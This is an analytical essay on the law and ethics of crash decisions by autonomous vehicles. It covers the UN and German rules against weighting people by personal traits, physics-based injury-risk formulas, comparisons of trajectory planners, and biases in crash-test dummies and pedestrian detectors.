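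In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted what UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The binding text is UN Regulation No. 185, which applies to cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation's core as a "safety case", a documented argument by the manufacturer that the system poses no unreasonable risk, backed by a safety management system within the company. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the parallel proposal for a global technical regulation, lists similar duties, along with tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after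 the cars are on sale. The summary mentions no ban on weighting people by personal characteristics, though it is short and could easily omit a single clause. A duty to keep risk reasonable is not such a ban, because a car could be very safe overall and still favour the young in a rare unavoidable crash.

In 2023, Kirchmair reported no equivalent of the German clause in Britain or China, which were still adapting their laws. Britain has since passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets the goal that self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard, too, covers how much risk a car creates but not who bears it. Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on such dilemmas in the United States.

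### Testing the wording

The German and European clauses apply only when the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, so a manufacturer may use personal characteristics in ordinary driving. The system that Pu and colleagues describe, which brakes earlier for a child than for an adult, would breach neither clause, although a person-blind rule would forbid it. The legal ban is much closer to premise 2, which rejects ranking people, than to a person-blind rule.

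Neither clause defines "personal characteristic". The German government's notes give age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples, so other characteristics can count too. Body size seems to be part of physical constitution. A car that spared the taller of two people because he was tall would clearly break the law.

It is less clear whether the law allows a car to use height to estimate where its bonnet would strike each person and how badly. On a narrower reading, "weighting" means counting one person's life for more than another's, so predicting an injury is not weighting, and the car may use height, and perhaps even age, to make its predictions more accurate. On a broader reading, the car weights people by a characteristic whenever that characteristic changes whom it hits. The word "weighting" favours the narrower reading, but the commission's original ban on "any distinction"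 favours the broader one. In the case of the child and the old man, the narrower reading would let a car steer towards the child because a frail old man is more likely to die, which in effect ranks them by age, whatever the designer intended.

The European Commission's regulation requires cars to detect wheelchair users and respond to them appropriately. Shortly after the ban on weighting, it also states that the car's strategy for avoiding or softening a crash should take the vulnerability of road users into account. It does not define vulnerability. If the term refers only to how people travel, so that pedestrians and cyclists are more vulnerable than people in cars, it is consistent with the ban. If it includes frailty or disability, the annex requires the car to consider a fact that the same annex forbids it to weigh. A wheelchair is a means of travel, like a bicycle, but it reveals far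 more about its user's body. The safest interpretation is probably that a car may leave a wheelchair user more room and brake for her sooner, but may not count the wheelchair for or against her when it cannot avoid hitting somebody.

Helmets are easier to classify. People put them on and take them off, so a helmet is hardly part of anyone's constitution. A car that steered towards the cyclist with the helmet because she was more likely to survive would therefore probably not violate either clause.

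The hardest question is whether the ban covers a measure that only correlates with age. Treating a group unequally through such a measure is called proxy discrimination. Both clauses forbid weighting "on the basis of" personal characteristics, a phrase that describes the inputs to a decision, not its effects on different groups. EU employment law is wider because it also restricts indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a group such as older workers at a particular disadvantage without good reason. According to a passage on gender equality in the notes to the German bill, the Act provides no basis for hidden disadvantages, but this is a prediction, not a rule that a regulator could enforce.

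If a manufacturer used "shorter than 1.2 metres" as a code for "child", a court would presumably treat the rule as a distinction by age. Using impact speed, by contrast, would most likely be lawful even if the resulting crashes killed more old people than young ones, because designers have a good reason to use it that has nothing to do with age.

The 2026 rules for self-parking cars require each manufacturer to specify the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The threshold depends only on size, but the people near it are all small children. Setting it too high would conflict with the duty to avoid every collision. This duty protects a toddler better than the ban on weighting people does, because a car that fails to detect her has not weighted anyone.

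### The choice that the law leaves open

Kirchmair mainly criticises German law for excluding only some bad reasons for hitting one person instead of another. Unless the constitution forbids it, a manufacturer can program a car to save the larger group, stay in its lane or choose at random, as long as it ignores personal characteristics and does not put its customers first. Private companies therefore make the central choice. He argues that software needs far more precise instructions than a human driver does, and that the law will have to contain numbers to guide a machine.

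He bases this on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and obliges states to take steps to save lives. A state that required cars to spare the larger group would share responsibility for the deaths of the smaller one. If it prohibited this, more people would die than necessary. If it did neither, it would leave a matter of life and death to companies. He thinks Article 2 probably neither requires nor forbids a rule that saves the larger number, but that a state has to decide and give its reasons. He leans towards such a rule, partly because road users who did not know which group they would be in would prefer it, and partly because surveys find that most people support it.

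The Bundesregierung defended its restraint in the notes to the bill, arguing that nobody can list every dilemma in advance, so detailed rules for individual cases would leave many gaps and a general framework for programmers is more appropriate. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the report of the EU's expert group, likewise offered no concrete solution for all dilemmas and recommended that the public take part in finding one. The state of the technology is another reason to wait. Kirchmair himself expects cars to be able to count the people on each path well before they can predict who would survive, and a formula written into law now might be a poor one.

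These arguments are strong against a catalogue of individual dilemmas but weak against a rule on numbers. "Spare the larger group" and "never turn the car towards someone who was not in danger" are both as general as the ban on personal characteristics, and a car that can count people could follow either. The obstacle is more likely to be the 2006 judgment. The Constitutional Court might strike down a statute that ordered cars to sacrifice the smaller group, and a statute that forbade it would be unpopular. But if legislators leave the question open, manufacturers may answer it differently, and whether a pedestrian lives could then depend on the make of the car.

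Parliament could reduce this drawback without settling the dispute by making each manufacturer publish the decision rule its cars follow. The lone cyclist could then at least find out what the cars around her will do. Some of the groundwork exists. The Ethics Commission wanted guidance on programming to be public and open to review by an independent body. The government's bill required the keepers of self-driving cars to store data on accidents and near misses, and allowed the federal motor transport authority to demand it.

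## Estimating crash harm from speed, mass and angle

A car needs numbers to apply whatever decision rule its manufacturer chooses. Planning software that estimates harm from physical quantities first draws up a set of paths the car could follow over the next few seconds. For each path, it predicts where everyone nearby will be and how likely the car is to hit them. It then estimates the speed, masses and angle of every possible collision and converts these into each person's risk of injury. Finally, it combines the risks into a score for each path, and the car follows the path with the best score. The procedure repeats a fraction of a second later.

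### From speed to injury

A car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a car has only about half as much energy at 35 km/h as at 50 km/h. Braking therefore helps a great deal even when it comes too late to prevent the crash.

Kinetic energy describes the car, but a person's injuries depend more on how sharply their own motion changes. Engineers measure this by delta-v, the change in a road user's velocity during the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate it for one party to a collision as

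Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two parties, v₁ and v₂ their speeds, and α the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which they come together. The fraction divides that speed between them, and the lighter party gets the larger share. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. If two cars of 1,000 kg and 2,000 kg meet head-on, each at 50 km/h, delta-v is 67 km/h for the light car and 33 km/h for the heavy one.

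An injury-risk curve turns such a number into a probability of serious injury or death. Researchers fit the curve to crash records, which are often patchy. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) cites a British study of 108 crashes between vehicles and pedestrians. The injuries were fatal in 4% of cases at 30 to 40 km/h, 13% at 40 to 50, 11% at 50 to 60, and 50% above 60. Being hit at 55 km/h is surely no safer than being hit at 45, so the dip at 50 to 60 comes from the small number of cases, and a smooth curve removes it.

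Geisslinger and colleagues use an S-shaped curve,

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))

in which c₂ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. They fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. H is the probability of an injury rated at least 3 on a six-point medical scale. They deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but as a result the curve counts an injury just above the threshold the same as a death. They also made the curve symmetrical between the left and right sides of the car, because the raw data would have biased it against front-seat passengers.

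The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by H. If the car has a 1% chance of hitting a cyclist and H would be 0.3, the cyclist's risk is 0.003. This risk changes from moment to moment along a path, and the planner uses the highest value. It can't simply add the values, because they all belong to the same near miss.

### Three rules applied to the same crash

Suppose a car cannot stop in time and has two paths. On path A it will hit one pedestrian at 40 km/h, and on path B it will hit three at 30 km/h. Let the probability that a pedestrian dies be

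P = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 0.1v))

where v is the impact speed in km/h. This curve is only an illustration and does not come from crash data. It gives a risk of 0.269 at 40 km/h and 0.119 at 30 km/h. Adding up everyone's risk on a path gives the expected deaths, which is the average number of people who would die if the same crash happened many times.

| Criterion | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
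| Impact speed | 40 km/h | 30 km/h | B |
| Highest risk to any one person | 0.27 | 0.12 | B |
| Expected deaths | 0.27 | 0.36 | A |

All three criteria are person-blind and use the same measurements. Over 100 such crashes, a car that minimises expected deaths would kill about 27 people, and a car that follows either of the other criteria would kill about 36. But the 27 would all be people who faced more than twice the risk of anyone on path B.

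The answer also depends on the shape of the curve. Path A has fewer expected deaths only if the risk at 40 km/h is less than three times the risk at 30, and here it is about 2.3 times. The steeper curve P = 1 / (1 + exp(9 − 0.2v)) gives the same risk at 40 km/h but less than 5% at 30, so path B would be better on all three criteria. Davnall quotes a study by Rosén and Sander in which a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 and more than five times the risk at 30. These figures suggest a ratio of roughly 2.5 between 40 and 30 km/h, so real curves may be close to the threshold. Even if everyone agreed to minimise deaths, the car could therefore take a different path depending on which of two well-made curves it used.

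### Protecting the person at greatest risk

Leben (2017) offers a philosophical defence of the second criterion in the table. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* borrows John Rawls's idea of an original position, in which people bargain over rules without knowing which place in society they will occupy. Leben's algorithm takes the car's estimate of each person's chance of survival under each available action, then selects the action that a self-interested person in the original position would agree to. Leben follows Rawls in assuming that this person would use maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The pedestrian on path A has a 73% chance of surviving, and each of those on path B has an 88% chance, so the car would take path B.

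Most of the argument depends on the assumption about maximin. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four pedestrians has a 6.7% chance of dying if the car takes path A and an 8.9% chance if it takes path B. If she cares only about her own survival, she should choose path A, for the same reason that Taurek's islanders want the rescue ship to go to the larger group. She would choose path B only if she wanted to avoid the worst position however unlikely she was to be in it.

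With larger groups, maximin becomes very hard to accept. Suppose one path gives a single person a 10% chance of surviving, while another gives each of fifty people 11%. Maximin would send the car into the fifty, and on average more than 44 of them would die. A difference of one percentage point seems far too small to justify so many deaths, even though none of the fifty is quite as badly placed as the single person would have been. The philosopher Geoff Keeling also rejects Leben's answer, in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017).

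### Combining the criteria

The Munich planner includes the worst case as one of several factors with adjustable weights, so the worst case alone doesn't determine the decision. Geisslinger and colleagues measure total risk as the average risk across all road users, and inequality as the average difference in risk between pairs of them.

The two-path example shows how these costs can conflict. The figures below use the illustrative probabilities as harm scores and leave out the people in the car.

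| Cost | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Worst harm | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.47 | 0.27 |

With equal weights, the planner takes path B. To make it take path A, a designer would have to give the average risk more than ten times the weight of each of the other two terms. The choice of weights therefore determines which pedestrians the car hits, and the weights can't be derived from measurements.

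The cost for the worst harm ignores how likely the collision is. If it were the only cost, a car would accept an almost certain minor collision to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a severe one. Geisslinger and colleagues let designers raise this cost to a power greater than 1, which shrinks it because harm scores lie between 0 and 1.

Another term gives a person's risk less weight in the average if that person is partly responsible for the danger. Suppose the three pedestrians on path B had crossed against a red light and the planner gave each of them a responsibility of 0.5. Their combined risk would then count as 0.18 instead of 0.36, and even a planner that looked only at total risk would hit them. The rule is still person-blind, since it depends on what people did, not who they are. But a car can't tell why they did it. As Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge, a pedestrian may run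 into the road out of carelessness or because somebody is chasing him.

They ran the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, along with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while those to the car were similar.

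In the simulated collisions, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to other road users, although there were few accidents to compare. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left responsibility out of the test. The ethical planner shifts estimated risk in the intended direction, but it is uncertain how many injuries this would prevent.

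### Comparing passengers with pedestrians

A car may also have to choose between pedestrians and its own passengers. Pickering and Burnham simulate a car that must hit either a rigid barrier or a group of pedestrians. They measure the danger to pedestrians by impact speed, and the danger to passengers by how far the front of the car crumples. Their model treats the car as a mass on a spring, so the depth of crumpling is the impact speed times the square root of the car's mass-to-stiffness ratio. The car is a Toyota Yaris with a crumple zone 0.59 metres long. If the front crumples further than this, the damage reaches the passenger compartment.

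Pickering and Burnham compare metres of crumpling with metres per second by placing both on a severity scale from 1 to 5. The five levels score 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400 points, which are the squares of the factorials of 1 to 5. A crash between two levels gets a weighted average of their scores. The software multiplies the result by the number of people on each path and steers towards the lower total. They made the scale steep so that the car would avoid severe crashes. One person at level 4 therefore counts as much as sixteen people at level 3, a ratio that nobody could confirm from crash records.

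In their main example, a car travelling at 72 km/h has 10 metres to brake and would reach either target at 62 km/h. They score the harm at 476 points for two pedestrians and 390 for two passengers, so the car hits the barrier. But the 390 figure does not follow from their formula. The car crumples by 0.687 metres, about 70% of the way from level 3 to level 4. The harm to each passenger should therefore be 0.7054 × 576 + 0.2946 × 36, or about 417 points, for a total of about 834.

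Pickering and Burnham appear to have swapped the two weights. Another sign of the mistake is that their published harm per passenger falls from 264 points with one passenger to 195 with two, even though the heavier car crumples further. With the correct figure, the car would hit the two pedestrians. It would even hit three, with a harm score of 715 points, to spare its two passengers.

This corrected result is also doubtful, because it assumes that crumpling the whole front of the car is about as bad for a passenger as a 56 km/h impact is for a pedestrian. In the British crashes, half of the pedestrians hit at more than 60 km/h died. Davnall quotes a study by Richards in which 17% of drivers died in frontal impacts with a delta-v of 64 km/h (40 mph). The two studies are not strictly comparable, and the British one is small, but they suggest that a pedestrian is in much more danger at this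 speed than a passenger. The formula implies the opposite, giving 238 points for each pedestrian and 417 for each passenger. Speed and crumpling are both physical measurements, but the formula relies on an assumption to convert them to the same scale, and that assumption could determine who dies in this case.

### Planners from 2025 and 2026

The Munich planner scores each path while the car is driving. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the same harm formula and the same measures of average risk, inequality and worst harm, but applies them during training. The software learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in response to rewards and penalties. It earns rewards for making progress, while a separate limit caps how badly it may score overall on the ethical measures. Since dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, the training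 replays them more often than others.

Li and Okhrin trained the software on 1,300 recorded scenes from American cities and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the ethical version's average risk score for other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version that considered only the car's own risk and 0.398 for a version without any ethical cost. The ethical version also had the lowest risk to the car itself. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car, but at the loosest limit the selfish version had a slightly lower risk to itself.

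Training makes the car's choices harder to audit. An investigator can check how the Munich planner scored each path and see why it rejected one, but a trained network produces a manoeuvre without these scores. Its choices depend partly on the points it received during training. In this case, the software gained 25 points for reaching its destination, lost 10 for hitting another vehicle and lost 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

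*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* addresses a different weakness in earlier planners, which estimate risk only from the car's own information. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its sensors may detect her and its planner may rate the manoeuvre as safe, while she has no idea the car is there. The 2026 planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do next. The paper fairly criticises the Munich planner for ignoring this uncertainty. It also criticises that planner for ignoring that a crash can be much worse for one party than for the other, but this seems mistaken, because the delta-v formula already gives the lighter party the larger change in velocity.

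Simulations of the 2026 planner in 683 scenarios compared counting only the car's own risk, counting only the risk to other road users, and averaging the two. Compared with counting only the car's own risk, averaging lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. At one T-junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when it counted only its own risk, but waited when it used the average. Counting only the risk to others gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making other people much safer.

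These percentages come from a model in which the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand and the other vehicles did not react. They are better evidence of how the method distributes risk than of how many injuries it would prevent.

*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) goes beyond physical risk. It considers the expectations of policymakers and society as well as those of road users, and notes that these groups may prioritize safety, legality, efficiency and social norms differently.

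### Braking in a straight line

A planner is useful in an emergency only if the car has more than one path worth considering. Davnall argues that a single car with working brakes should always brake in a straight line, because braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip and a tyre that starts to slide grips less. If that is right, such a car has only one path worth considering.

Suppose the tyres can change the car's velocity by at most 8 metres per second every second, in any direction. The car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead. If the car uses all its grip to brake, it hits her at about 21 km/h. To miss her, it might need 5 m/s² of the available 8 for steering. That leaves about 6.2 m/s² for braking, because the two forces act at right angles and combine by Pythagoras' theorem. The car then moves about two metres to the side and hits anyone standing there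 at about 30 km/h. On the illustrative curve, the risk of death is 5% for the pedestrian ahead if the car only brakes, and 12% for a person at the side if it swerves.

In this example, swerving more than doubles the danger even if the car doesn't skid. But if three people stood ahead and one stood to the side, swerving would still reduce expected deaths from 0.15 to 0.12. The physics of grip is therefore a strong reason to brake when the same number of people are at risk either way, but it does not settle cases where the numbers differ.

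Davnall answers that the car cannot rely on its count. Its sensors see a crowd from the side, so two people on the pavement may hide a third. Children who have run into the road may jump back towards the pavement, into the path of the swerving car. The car may also misjudge the height of a kerb or the grip of a verge. These are good reasons for current cars to brake. Better sensors and maps would weaken them, but would not remove the limit on grip.

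Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also recommends braking as the default, at least until cars can reliably estimate the added risk of swerving. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral researcher. He points to a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, which allows an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe as braking, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. A car that followed this regulation could not swerve into one person to save three.

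### The objection that such dilemmas never happen

Many engineers doubt that a car will ever face a choice like the one between paths A and B. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, said in 2016 that the answer is "almost always" to slam on the brakes. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that developers expect self-driving systems to notice potential collisions sooner than people do. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) argues that attention to such dilemmas distracts experts from design choices that matter far more morally.

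The objection is probably right about crashes. A real dilemma arises only if the collision is unavoidable, every path leads to a person, and the car still has enough grip and information to choose between paths. A car that notices danger early and slows down in time will rarely meet all these conditions.

But a car also distributes risk when nobody is about to crash. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a report from the Munich institute for AI ethics that took part in the planner's development, makes this point about everyday decisions such as when to brake and how much distance to keep. Suppose that passing a cyclist at one metre instead of one and a half raises the chance of hitting her from one in a million to two in a million. No single pass looks like a dilemma, but over 100 million passes the narrower gap would lead to about 100 more collisions. Moving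 further out would protect cyclists but could shift some of the risk to people in oncoming traffic.

In one of Li and Okhrin's test scenes, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road, with dense traffic coming the other way. The version without an ethical cost tries to overtake and leaves the cyclist very little room, while the ethical version stays behind her. Hölzer warns that a fall in total crashes can hide a shift of danger from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists.

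The reply to the engineers is therefore convincing, but it makes premise 4 harder to defend. In an unavoidable crash, the car has to weigh one person's safety against another's, and in ordinary traffic it must also weigh safety against travel time, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. Measurements can show how much risk the car adds by passing the cyclist more closely, but not how long its passengers should wait behind the cyclist to avoid that risk.

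Geisslinger and colleagues include this trade-off in their planner as a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking would exceed the maximum and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. They leave this value, like the weights, for society to decide. They suggest using the safety of human drivers as a first indication of where to set it, but they expect the public to demand considerably more safety from a machine.

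## When physical measures in traffic still single out groups

A car's speed and mass are the same whoever stands in front of it, so they seem to satisfy premise 3, that one can measure some physical quantities without ranking people. But most planners convert speed into a probability of injury, and the same impact injures some people far more than others, depending on their age, their build and what they are wearing.

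### The helmet problem

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes a car that cannot avoid crashing and chooses the least harmful crash. If it has to hit one of two motorcyclists, it hits the one wearing a helmet, because she is more likely to survive. Between two vehicles, it hits the one with the better safety rating. This rule uses no personal characteristics, only helmets and safety ratings, but it still directs the danger at people who spent money on protecting themselves.

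The fairness objection is that the helmeted rider loses the benefit of her own precaution, since the car uses her helmet as a reason to hit her and spare a stranger without one. This would be unfair even if she never learned how the car decides. Someone who wants to minimise deaths could answer that the other rider doesn't deserve to die for not wearing a helmet. He doesn't, but a coin toss wouldn't punish him either, since it gives both riders the same chance of being hit. In Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014), which used cases by the philosopher Patrick Lin, participants also preferred random chance to an informed choice.

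The incentive objection concerns what riders would do if they knew the rule. Suppose a rider who is hit has a 50% chance of dying without a helmet and a 30% chance with one, and the car tosses a coin when both riders or neither wear helmets. Each rider's risk of death then depends on whether each of them wears a helmet.

| | The other rider is bareheaded | The other rider has a helmet |
|---|---|---|
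| She is bareheaded | 25% | 0% |
| She has a helmet | 30% | 15% |

In such a crash, she is safer without a helmet whatever the other rider does, even though both would be safer if both wore one than if neither did. But a helmet also lowers her risk by 20 percentage points in crashes where no car is choosing between riders. If other riders wear helmets, she would gain by taking hers off only if these dilemmas were at least a third more common than all other crashes of the same severity. If other riders don't wear helmets, the dilemmas would have to be more than four times as common. They are surely much rarer, so the objection is weak for a rider who works out the odds, although she might react to a news report instead. The objection would be stronger against a planner that took helmets into account in ordinary traffic and passed helmeted cyclists more closely on every trip.

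Some cars already brake less reliably for pedestrians who wear reflective clothing for safety, although nobody designed them to. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three ordinary small SUVs with automatic emergency braking at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road at night. The Honda never slowed when the mannequin wore a reflective jacket or reflective strips, and the Mazda never slowed for the strips, yet both braked in some trials when the mannequin wore plain black. The Subaru stopped in nearly every trial. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke up the human outline that the software uses to detect pedestrians.

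Three models are too few to represent all cars, but the American motoring organisation AAA found a similar problem in four others. According to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, braking systems avoided the pedestrian in 60% of AAA's night tests in 2025, up from none in 2019, but high-visibility clothing sometimes improved avoidance and sometimes prevented detection entirely. The incentive is worse than in the helmet case because the clothing matters every time a car approaches at night.

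### Two pedestrians and one speed

Unlike wearing a helmet, age isn't something people can change. Suppose a car has to hit one of two pedestrians, at 30 km/h in either case. The younger one has a 0.119 probability of dying, the risk at that speed on the illustrative curve in the previous section. The older one is frailer and has a 0.269 probability of dying, the risk on the same curve at 40 km/h.

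A planner that uses one curve for everybody assigns both pedestrians the same risk, so it rates the two paths equally. If it tosses a coin, the expected number of deaths is 0.194. A planner whose curve includes age always hits the younger pedestrian, which lowers the expected deaths to 0.119. A designer could also use age to equalise the two pedestrians' risk of dying, by having the car hit the younger one 69% of the time.

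| Rule | Younger person's risk of death | Older person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.194 |
| Hit the person more likely to survive | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 |
| Equalise the risk of death | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.165 |

Neither the age-blind curve nor the one that includes age is neutral between the two pedestrians. With the age-blind curve, they are equally likely to be hit, but the older one is more than twice as likely to die, and 1,000 such crashes would kill about 75 more people than necessary. With the curve that includes age, the younger one bears all the risk because of her age. Equalising the risk of death seems fair in a different way, but the car would need to know their ages to do it.

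A designer who uses the blind curve knows before she sells the car that more of the older pedestrians will die. A defender of the curve might say that the program treats both people alike and that the difference in deaths comes from their bodies. That is a fair account of the cause, but it doesn't settle what the designer should do about the difference.

The blind curve has another problem when the speeds differ. Suppose the car would hit the younger person at 35 km/h or the older one at 30 km/h, and the older person's risk at any speed equals the younger person's at a speed 10 km/h higher. The blind planner chooses the lower speed and hits the older person, whose risk of death is 0.269, when the younger person's would have been 0.182. In this example, the planner picks the more dangerous path whenever the older person's impact speed is lower by less than 10 km/h. These errors increase the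 harm the planner is meant to reduce, and they always fall on older people.

Statisticians would call this a failure of calibration, meaning that predicted and actual outcomes don't match. A single curve fitted to equal numbers of young and old pedestrians would predict a risk of 0.194 at 30 km/h. That is right on average but too high for the young and too low for the old, much as a medical score can be accurate overall but wrong for one racial group.

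### How much bodies differ

The best-known figures on sex and age are old. Goodall quotes traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans's summary of an analysis of fatal crashes in the United States. When two identical cars collided, a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a driver aged 70 was three times as likely to die as one aged 20.

Simple comparisons of men's and women's crash injuries can mislead because men and women tend to drive different vehicles. Claims Journal (2021) reported on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In the crashes studied, more than 20% of the men were in pickup trucks, compared with less than 5% of the women. Men's vehicles also tended to be heavier than women's in the same class, so differences between vehicles accounted for part of the gap in injuries.

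NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, published a more careful comparison in 2026. It used national samples of police-reported crashes from 2000 to 2015 and from 2017 to 2022, and accounted for crash type, restraint use and seating position. Of its 150 statistical models, 26% showed a significantly higher risk for women. For injuries of at least moderate severity, the agency estimated that women's risk was 46% higher in frontal crashes and 55% higher in rollovers. Their risk of a foot or ankle injury in a frontal crash was 128% higher. The models estimate odds, which exaggerate a difference in risk when injuries are common. Risk also rose with each age group from 13 to over 65, except in rollovers.

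The gap between women's and men's risk of dying in a crash is much smaller in newer cars. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress, estimates that women were 18.3% more likely than men to die in a similar crash in cars from model years 1960 to 2009, but 6.3% more likely in cars from 2010 to 2020. For cars from 2015 to 2020, the estimate is 2.9%.

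Austrian records show a larger difference in injuries. *New study* (2026), from TU Graz, examined crashes from 2012 to 2024 in which a man and a woman were in the same vehicle. The woman was 1.6 times as likely as the man to be injured. Because they shared a vehicle, its weight and speed can't explain the gap, but where they sat could. The gap was especially large for female passengers and older women.

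So a planner's treatment of the sexes depends partly on which injuries it counts. In recent American cars, a single risk curve for men and women would be nearly accurate for deaths but could be badly wrong for broken ankles. The Munich planner counts only injuries of level 3 and above, and the report to Congress found that most differences between the sexes at those levels were not statistically significant. Using one curve for both sexes may therefore do little harm in that planner, but leaving out age is harder to defend. All these figures are for people inside vehicles, so a planner would need separate evidence for pedestrians.

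### Whose body the dummy represents

Engineers also estimate injuries with crash-test dummies, whose designers decide whose body counts as average. According to NHTSA's report to Congress, early dummies centred on a midsize man, and engineers scaled this design down to a very small woman and up to a large man. Neither the male dummy in American federal tests nor the standard female dummy resembles a woman of average size. The male dummy is 5 ft 9 in (1.75 m) tall and weighs 170 lb (77 kg), according to *America needs fat dummies* (2026), an episode of a podcast on car safety. The female dummy is 4 ft 11 in (1.50 m) tall and weighs 108 lb (49 kg). It represents the smallest 5% of American women, according to Future Transport News' *Design details finalised for first of its kind female crash test dummy*.

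The shape and response of THOR-05F, a new American crash test dummy, are based on female bodies. NHTSA and the manufacturer Humanetics began building prototypes in 2015, and the agency released the design in November 2025. Carmakers can now buy the dummy, but NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that new-car safety tests were not expected to include it until 2027 or 2028. The government still has to adopt a final rule before it considers using the dummy in its safety ratings. THOR-05F represents a very small woman, and NHTSA is still collecting data on whether it needs a dummy of average female size. Parts for a redesigned side-impact dummy, WorldSID-05F, were in production when the agency reported to Congress.

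European countries apply vehicle rules that they develop through the United Nations, where a working group on "equitable occupant protection" is studying the problem. In March 2026 the group was still asking its three task forces to set priorities, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. One of its papers, *Evaluation for development of regulations for whiplash protection in vehicle seats* (2026), states that the only dummy available for rear impacts represents an average man, although women have a greater risk of long-term neck injury. The UN forum has meanwhile adopted an amendment to its seat rules that aims to protect smaller people, particularly female drivers, from whiplash.

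Researchers have built average-sized female dummies for rear-impact tests. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Linder, Kullgren and Svensson (2026) tested an average female and an average male dummy at 16 km/h in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. They chose these seats because real crash records showed that the seats protected men's and women's necks differently. The two dummies moved in noticeably different ways, and the researchers concluded that results for one sex do not adequately predict the response of the other.

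The choice of crash-test dummy also affects Goodall's car, which prefers to hit the vehicle with the better safety rating. A rating from tests with a midsize male dummy is weaker evidence of how an average woman in that vehicle would fare. A planner fitted to crash records, like the one from Munich, avoids this error. But the records come from cars that engineers developed with the same dummies, so the dummies still influence who gets hurt.

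### Who the car fails to see

A planner can't estimate the risk to a pedestrian the car hasn't detected. Detection software usually looks for people in camera images and takes no personal characteristic as an input, but it can still miss some groups more often than others.

The clearest evidence concerns children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images in which annotators had marked pedestrians as children or adults. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. The images included only 591 children, but the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. This is probably because children are smaller, so they take up less of the image and are harder to detect. Even the two most accurate detectors missed about 26% of children and 5% of adults.

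The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Earlier work found that detectors performed worse on people with darker skin, especially in poor light. Li and colleagues found average miss rates of 30.2% for light-skinned and 29.7% for dark-skinned pedestrians, and the three detectors with a significant difference missed light-skinned people more often. They also found that the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men at night, though the rates were almost identical during the day.

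*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), a more recent and much larger study, tested eight detectors, including newer ones, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were worse at finding people seen from the side, as people crossing in front of a car usually are, and people with their legs together, who are often standing still. Hiding a person's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. The study did not compare children with adults, so it doesn't show whether newer detectors have closed that gap.

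A car that misses a person in one image can still avoid hitting them, because it takes many images a second and may also use radar or laser sensors. But if the camera detects a child later, the car has less distance to brake, so even a short delay can raise the impact speed.

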